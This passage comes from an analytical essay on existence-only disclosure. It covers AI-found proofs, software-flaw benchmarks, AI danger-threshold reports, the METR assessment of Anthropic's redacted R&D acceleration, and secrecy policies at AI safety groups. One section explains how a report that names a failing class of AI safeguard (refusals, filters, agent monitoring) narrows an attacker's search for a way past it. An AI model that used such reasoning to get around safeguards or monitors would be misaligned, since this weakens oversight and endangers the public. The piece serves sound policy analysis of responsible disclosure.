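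Anthropic had also published its full proof. If OpenAI started only after seeing it, the case would show how fast a company can work when it has a rival's method. It would test the effect of existence news only if OpenAI had heard beforehand that Anthropic had a proof, but nothing about how the proof worked. Buckmaster was right to ask OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt about Navier–Stokes.

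### Looking for flaws in software

Willison compared the Navier–Stokes episode to what was happening in computer security. He cited the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who had argued that a rumor of a bug is now enough to find an exploit, because anyone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can send AI agents to look for it.

This somewhat weakens Project Zero's defense of its notices. Nobody is surprised to learn that complex software has flaws, but an attacker who reads a notice naming a product also learns that a skilled team recently found a flaw there and that a fix may be weeks away. That was a weak reason to start a search when one took an expert a month, but it may be enough if a search costs a few hundred dollars.

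CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer to measuring how much such information helps. It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. An agent has to write an input that crashes the faulty version of a program without crashing the repaired one, and the researchers can vary how much they tell the agent.

| Level | What the agent receives |
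|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty code |
| 1 | The code and a written description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashes |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code |

In the original 2025 experiments, agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 percent of the flaws at level 0, about 9 percent at level 1 and about 17 percent at level 3. Adding a description more than doubled the success rate. But a description is much more than existence news, since it can reveal what kind of mistake the programmers made and in which part of the code. On the ladder of disclosure, a description belongs with concepts, and the repair is close to a method.

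Level 0 is the benchmark's closest equivalent to hearing only that a flaw exists, and it barely helped GPT-4.1. But the score may understate what an attacker would gain, because agents earned no credit for finding a different flaw, and an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

Models have improved a lot since then. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent of the flaws at level 1, so such a model needs little beyond a description for most of these flaws. Someone deciding whether to publish a description most needs to know the difference between the model's results at level 0 and level 1, but this figure covers only level 1.

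CyberGym also can't measure the effect of existence news, because every program in it has a flaw and every agent's task is to find one. No group of agents has to decide whether a program is worth searching.

### What cheap search changes

The rival in the earlier example would wait two years, search for three and spend five making the result work. News that ends the wait saves it 20 percent of that time. If AI makes the search a hundred times faster, the search takes 11 days, and the same news saves 2 years out of about 7, or 28 percent. The change is modest because making the result work still takes five years.

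Some results, such as proofs, don't have to be built after they are found. If a rival would otherwise wait two years before starting a three-year search for a proof, the news saves it 40 percent of its time. With a search a hundred times faster, the news saves 2 years out of 2.03, or nearly 99 percent, so revealing that the proof exists gives almost all of it away.

Cheap search also makes existence news matter less, because rivals can start searching without it. If a result is worth $100 million and a search costs $50 million, a rival should try only if it thinks the chance of success is above 50 percent. If the search costs $50,000, a chance of 0.05 percent is enough. Rivals that once needed reassurance will go ahead even if they think they will probably fail, so the effect Wiener described, in which the news removes doubt, shrinks.

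The effect on attention lasts longer, because even cheap attempts cost money and there are many problems to try. Suppose a company could set its agents to work on any of 1,000 problems, at $5 million each, and the agents could currently solve ten of them. If it picks problems at random, it needs 91 attempts on average to solve one, at a total cost of $455 million. If it hears that a similar model has solved a particular problem, it can start with that one and spend $5 million. OpenAI's search in September was a smaller example, in which a rumor narrowed the list to a handful.

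The useful part of such news is often that present-day AI can solve the problem, which can matter even when nobody doubts the answer. P ≠ NP, a more famous relative of VP ≠ VNP, is an example. Aaronson gives it a 96 percent chance of being true, so news of a proof would hardly change his mind about whether it is. But he doesn't know whether a proof will come tomorrow or in a year, and Computational Complexity considers one far out of reach for people and machines alike. If a company announced a proof but withheld it, that would settle the disagreement, and its competitors would presumably put all their spare computing power into finding one.

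Knowing which approaches fail saves less time when many can be tried at once. A team that can try only one approach a year may lose a decade to bad ones. A company with thousands of agents can try ten at once and finish as soon as the right one works, so knowing which nine to skip saves it money but not much time. This narrows the gap in value between knowing that a result exists and knowing the concept behind it. But the right approach has to be among those tried, and the agents in the contest over Google's circuits apparently lacked it at first.

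All of this depends on answers being easy to check. Computers can check a formal proof or test whether an input crashes a program, so agents can fail thousands of times without losing much time or money. Where checking an idea means firing a kiln or measuring a crystal, agents can suggest more ideas but still have to wait for the results. They also can't supply enriched uranium. R1 falls somewhere in between, because testing an idea about how to train a large model means training one, or at least a smaller version, and the chips for that are expensive and scarce.

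Some results need far more computing power than others. The Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents and a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. But in the same week as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a faster method for a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is available to the public. News of a result like theirs gives anybody with a subscription a realistic chance of reproducing it, while only a few companies have that chance with a result that takes 10,000 agents.

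### Testing it on AI agents

AI agents are better subjects than physicists for testing how much it helps to know that a result exists. Any physicist Livermore could recruit in 1964 already knew about Hiroshima, but a laboratory can take a model whose training ended before a result came out, keep it off the internet, and run it repeatedly from the same starting point.

The laboratory would collect problems that people solved after the model's training ended, and mix in similar ones that remain unsolved. As in the experiment proposed for human teams, the model would get only the problem in some runs, and in others the laboratory would also tell it truthfully whether anyone had solved the problem. In a third group of runs, the model would get the central idea as well. Each run would have a fixed budget, and the laboratory would record how much of it the model used before succeeding or giving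 up.

If the news raised the success rate from 10 percent to 20 percent, the laboratory would need about 200 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would be better to spread the runs over many problems, since repeated runs on one problem tend to succeed or fail together. Three groups would cost $60,000 at $100 a run, but $3.9 billion at the $6.5 million that Navier–Stokes might have cost, so the problems would have to be much easier.

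The news might make little difference in this experiment. Models train largely on problems that have answers, so an agent may assume that any problem it receives can be solved, as George Dantzig did when he mistook unsolved problems for homework. A second version should give each agent a list of 100 problems and a budget large enough for only ten, and tell some of the agents which problems other people have solved. This would measure how the news affects which problems agents choose to work on.

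Neither version would capture the most important decision in September, when people at OpenAI heard a rumor and committed millions of dollars. Studying such decisions would require AI companies to log the date of every large search, the reason for starting it and what they had heard about rivals' work. An auditor could then compare searches that followed a rumor with those that didn't. With such logs, an auditor could have determined within a day whether OpenAI started on VP ≠ VNP before or after it heard about Anthropic's proof.

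## Existence-only reports of hazardous AI safety findings

AI safety researchers sometimes find things that others could misuse. A test may show that a model can help with making weapons, or an experiment meant to explain how models learn may reveal a cheaper way to train them. The team can announce the finding and withhold the details, as Google did with its quantum attack. How much that gives away depends partly on who the rivals are. Some are competing AI companies, while others want to misuse an existing system and usually spend far less on each attempt.

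### A model that crosses a danger threshold

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise extra precautions for any model that crosses one. Suppose a company announces that a named model has crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, but withholds the test questions and the model's answers.

Competing companies learn very little from being told only that a model has a dangerous ability. They can test their own models for the same ability, and they expect each generation to be better at it. The main way to produce the ability is to train a more capable model, which they are already spending many millions of dollars to do.

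Someone who wants such a weapon learns more, because they now know which of dozens of models is worth trying. If the model is on sale, trying it costs a subscription. If anyone can download it, the company can't withdraw it or see what people ask it. Adding a figure, such as how much further beginners got with the model's help, makes this worse because it is a claim about how easy the work has become, and a claim of that kind caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Anyone making the weapon would still have to obtain the germ, which a model can't supply.

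If the company hasn't released the model, outsiders can't test it. They do learn that it may be worth stealing.

### A class of safeguard that fails

Developers protect their models by training them to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring what AI agents do. Attackers already assume that all of these safeguards can fail, so a report that one has failed somewhere barely helps them. But attempts on a public system take few resources, and the attacker can usually see at once whether one worked.

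The wording of the report therefore matters. Suppose an attacker has 20 approaches to try, each takes two days, and only one works. Finding it takes 10.5 attempts on average, or 21 days. If the report describes the class of safeguard so specifically that only two approaches make sense, the average falls to 1.5 attempts, or three days. The description has removed 86 percent of the time without including any instructions. The team may sincerely believe that it has revealed only a failure, but by naming the class it has also shown the attacker which approaches to try.

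Figures can also help attackers. If the figures show that the same failure affects models from several companies, the cause is probably something the models share, so an attacker may need only one search for all of them.

A safer report would describe the consequence, for example by warning hospitals not to rely on a certain product to keep patient records confidential. The team could tell the product's maker the rest privately. This works well when a few companies run the safeguard, but badly when thousands of people run their own copies of a downloaded model, because nobody can reach them all privately.

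### A training result that speeds up capability

When the finding is a better training method, the rivals are other developers. They all believe better methods exist and constantly test ideas, but they are unsure which ideas deserve an expensive trial. They can test the finished model if it is on the market, but they can't watch its training.

The size of the gain can therefore matter more than its existence. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on training and has 30 untested ideas that would cost $1 million each to try. If it hears that a rival has cut training costs by 2 percent, matching the cut would save $10 million a year, so spending $30 million to look for the method is hardly urgent. If the rival has cut costs by half, matching the cut would save $250 million a year, and the company should probably test all 30 ideas at once. A safety team that wants to warn the public about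 rapid progress is likely to want to publish the size of the gain.

### A harmful product or a software flaw

A report that a software flaw exists, like Project Zero's notices, gives rivals little more than a place to look. It helps them most if it names a product few people were examining, or adds that the flaw is severe and that an AI model found it in an hour.

Harmful substances are different because somebody has to make them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug discovery company reported that in less than six hours their software had proposed 40,000 molecules it rated as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents. The researchers withheld the new molecules but published the general idea, so they disclosed a concept as well as a result.

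Chemists already knew that nerve agents existed. The new information was a performance figure, the speed of the search. A reader with similar software could probably repeat the search, but would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the substance without being killed by it.

### What METR published and what Anthropic redacted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. It reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could tell readers about the redactions.

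METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors go faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted left out.

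Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but couldn't describe. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of this project, adds that Anthropic also redacted the reasons behind the estimate of AI's share.

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic redacted |
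|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the current speed-up is due to AI? | Perhaps 80 percent | METR's reasons for thinking so |
| Could it go further? | Staff saw early signs that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

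METR also published results from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Other leading developers probably weren't surprised, since they use AI in their own research and can measure the effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the findings were consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up along with one of its models.

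Rivals did get a few clues. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, which rules out one explanation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them. A company that already uses AI agents to write code would learn little from this.

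The report could also show a competitor that it was behind. A developer whose own progress had sped up by only a fifth would have reason to ask what it was missing, and might invest sooner. Choi modeled this reaction in races between firms. There is no public evidence that any company has reacted this way, but the assessment is only a month old.

### What the public and the forecasters did with it

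The public mostly heard the conclusion. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, was that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out two important qualifications, the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's assessment. In August, Eli Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wrote that their forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines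 Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much. They now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down, and named METR's assessment as their biggest source.

A simple calculation gives almost the same factor. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, measured in proportional terms, its effect is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

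The same calculation gives 1.23 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.41 if it is three times as fast. METR said neither speed would surprise it. But 1.23 would hardly have been news, since Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So the forecast depends heavily on how fast progress actually is within that range, and the evidence that could narrow the range is largely secret.

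Cotra used the published figure to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling progress through algorithms alone means finding improvements two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding improvements, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

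Outsiders can therefore use one ratio to roughly estimate something else inside the company. The estimate doesn't show them how to achieve it, but a team that publishes a figure should expect readers to make this kind of calculation.

### Acting without the method

METR's assessment is good evidence in favor of existence-only reports. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Lifland and colleagues used it to argue for an industry-wide pause, and Mowshowitz backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. None of them needed to know how Anthropic trains its models to respond this way, and competitors probably gained little from the assessment.

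Publishing only the conclusion also lets a regulator ask the right company for the details. Regulators can read evidence in confidence, hire inspectors and set conditions, but only if they know that the finding exists. Hospitals and banks can stop relying on a weak product without learning how to attack it.

Revealing that something exists can also help safety measures spread. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, so they described the general idea while keeping the designs secret. The Soviet Union developed its own. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that sharing general ideas can be enough when a safety technology is fairly simple. More complex ones require tacit knowledge, so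 experts from rival countries have to work closely together, which is much harder to arrange.

This argument is in some tension with the hope that news of a result's existence won't help rivals. If people can copy a safety measure once they hear of it, they may be able to copy a dangerous result too. As the locks show, such news works well when the idea is simple and the listener has the skill to work out the rest, and both conditions can hold for a harmful idea. The safety case has one advantage, since the announcer can share the details if the listener gets stuck.

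### When nobody outside can check

In October 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick infant. They believed that existing antitoxins didn't work against it, so they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment was available. Most people would have thought this cautious approach sensible.

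In 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it, so the claim that had justified the secrecy was wrong. Scientists who had only the announcement couldn't have found this out, because testing a treatment requires the toxin or the information to make it.

The secrecy may still have been reasonable in 2013, since publishing the sequence of an untreatable poison could have been a terrible mistake. But it would have been better if several trusted laboratories had tested the toxin immediately. Researchers can tell the public only that a result exists and still share the material with laboratories they trust.

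AI companies' reports have a similar weakness. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

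The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold.

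METR had disagreed with the company before. METR (2026) judged that an earlier report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, that report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

An independent evaluator helps, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company and that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't solve this, because no program can certify a judgment based partly on interviews.

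Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company redacts something. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons can apply to the same paragraph, and a company worried about a dangerous race would redact much the same text as one protecting its profits. Someone without a stake in the company should therefore read the unredacted text.

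### Hiding even the existence

Some AI safety organizations have gone further and kept quiet about whether they had results at all. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that work meant to make AI easier to understand could also make it more powerful.

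In 2022 the London startup Conjecture published a policy for handling dangerous information. It sorted projects into secret, private and public, and restricted who could learn about each.

Neither organization continued to focus mainly on secret research. In 2020 MIRI reported that its main line of undisclosed work hadn't gone as well as it had hoped, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priority. Conjecture publicly described its main research approach in 2023, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, campaigned for limits on AI development, which is difficult to do while keeping quiet about the dangers.

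These histories don't show whether the secrecy worked. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI withheld anything that would have sped up a rival. Secrecy also cut its researchers off from criticism that could have helped them see sooner that an approach was failing, though other AI safety research has failed despite being public.

A common objection to hiding a result is that silence can inform rivals, as it did when American physicists' names vanished from the journals. The risk is greater for a company that normally publishes. Suppose a company releases test results for 95 percent of the models that stay below a danger threshold, and for none that cross it. An outsider thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of having crossed. If the company publishes nothing, the outsider should raise that to

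0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83 percent

MIRI's rule avoids much of this problem because it covers ordinary results as well as dangerous ones, so silence about any one project is little evidence that it found something dangerous. An AI company can't easily adopt the same rule, because it would have to stop publishing routine safety tests, and customers and regulators would lose the reassuring results along with the alarming ones.

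### Months gained by rivals and defenders

Whether to publish can depend on who gains more time. Take a finding that a widely used safeguard fails, and a report that reveals only this. All of the following numbers are assumptions:

- Without the report, rivals would wait 3 months before looking for the failure and then search for 9 months.
- The report ends the wait but doesn't shorten the search.
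- Without the report, defenders would hear about the failure from another research team after 8 months.
- Half of the defenders act on a report they can't check.
- A month gained by rivals does as much harm as a month gained by every defender does good.

Rivals gain 3 months. Half of the defenders gain 8 months and the rest gain nothing, for an average of 4. The report is therefore only just worth publishing, because defenders gain an average of one month more than rivals. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

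| Change | Rivals gain | Defenders gain | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 4 months | Defenders, by 1 |
| Rivals are already looking | 0 | 4 | Defenders, by 4 |
| Rivals would have waited a year | 12 | 4 | Rivals, by 8 |
| The wording cuts the search to 3 months | 9 | 4 | Rivals, by 5 |
| An auditor vouches for the report, so 90 percent of defenders act | 3 | 7.2 | Defenders, by 4.2 |
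| Most defenders have heard privately, so only 10 percent act because of the report | 3 | 0.8 | Rivals, by 2.2 |

A private warning can make a public report unnecessary, at least when the finder can reach most of the people who need the warning. But an auditor makes a public report more useful to defenders without giving rivals the method.

Now suppose AI cuts the rivals' search from 9 months to 1 week. The report still saves them 3 months, but that is now 93 percent of the time they would have needed without it, up from 25 percent. By the measure used throughout, the report now gives most of the result away. Defenders still gain more, but only if they would otherwise have gone at least 6 months without hearing of the failure, and faster AI might help another team find it and warn them sooner.

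With the other numbers fixed, the answer changes when the rivals' wait exceeds 4 months. That wait is also one of the hardest numbers to estimate. Attempted attacks or public contests can show that rivals have started looking, but without such signs, rivals may be searching in secret or may never have thought to look.
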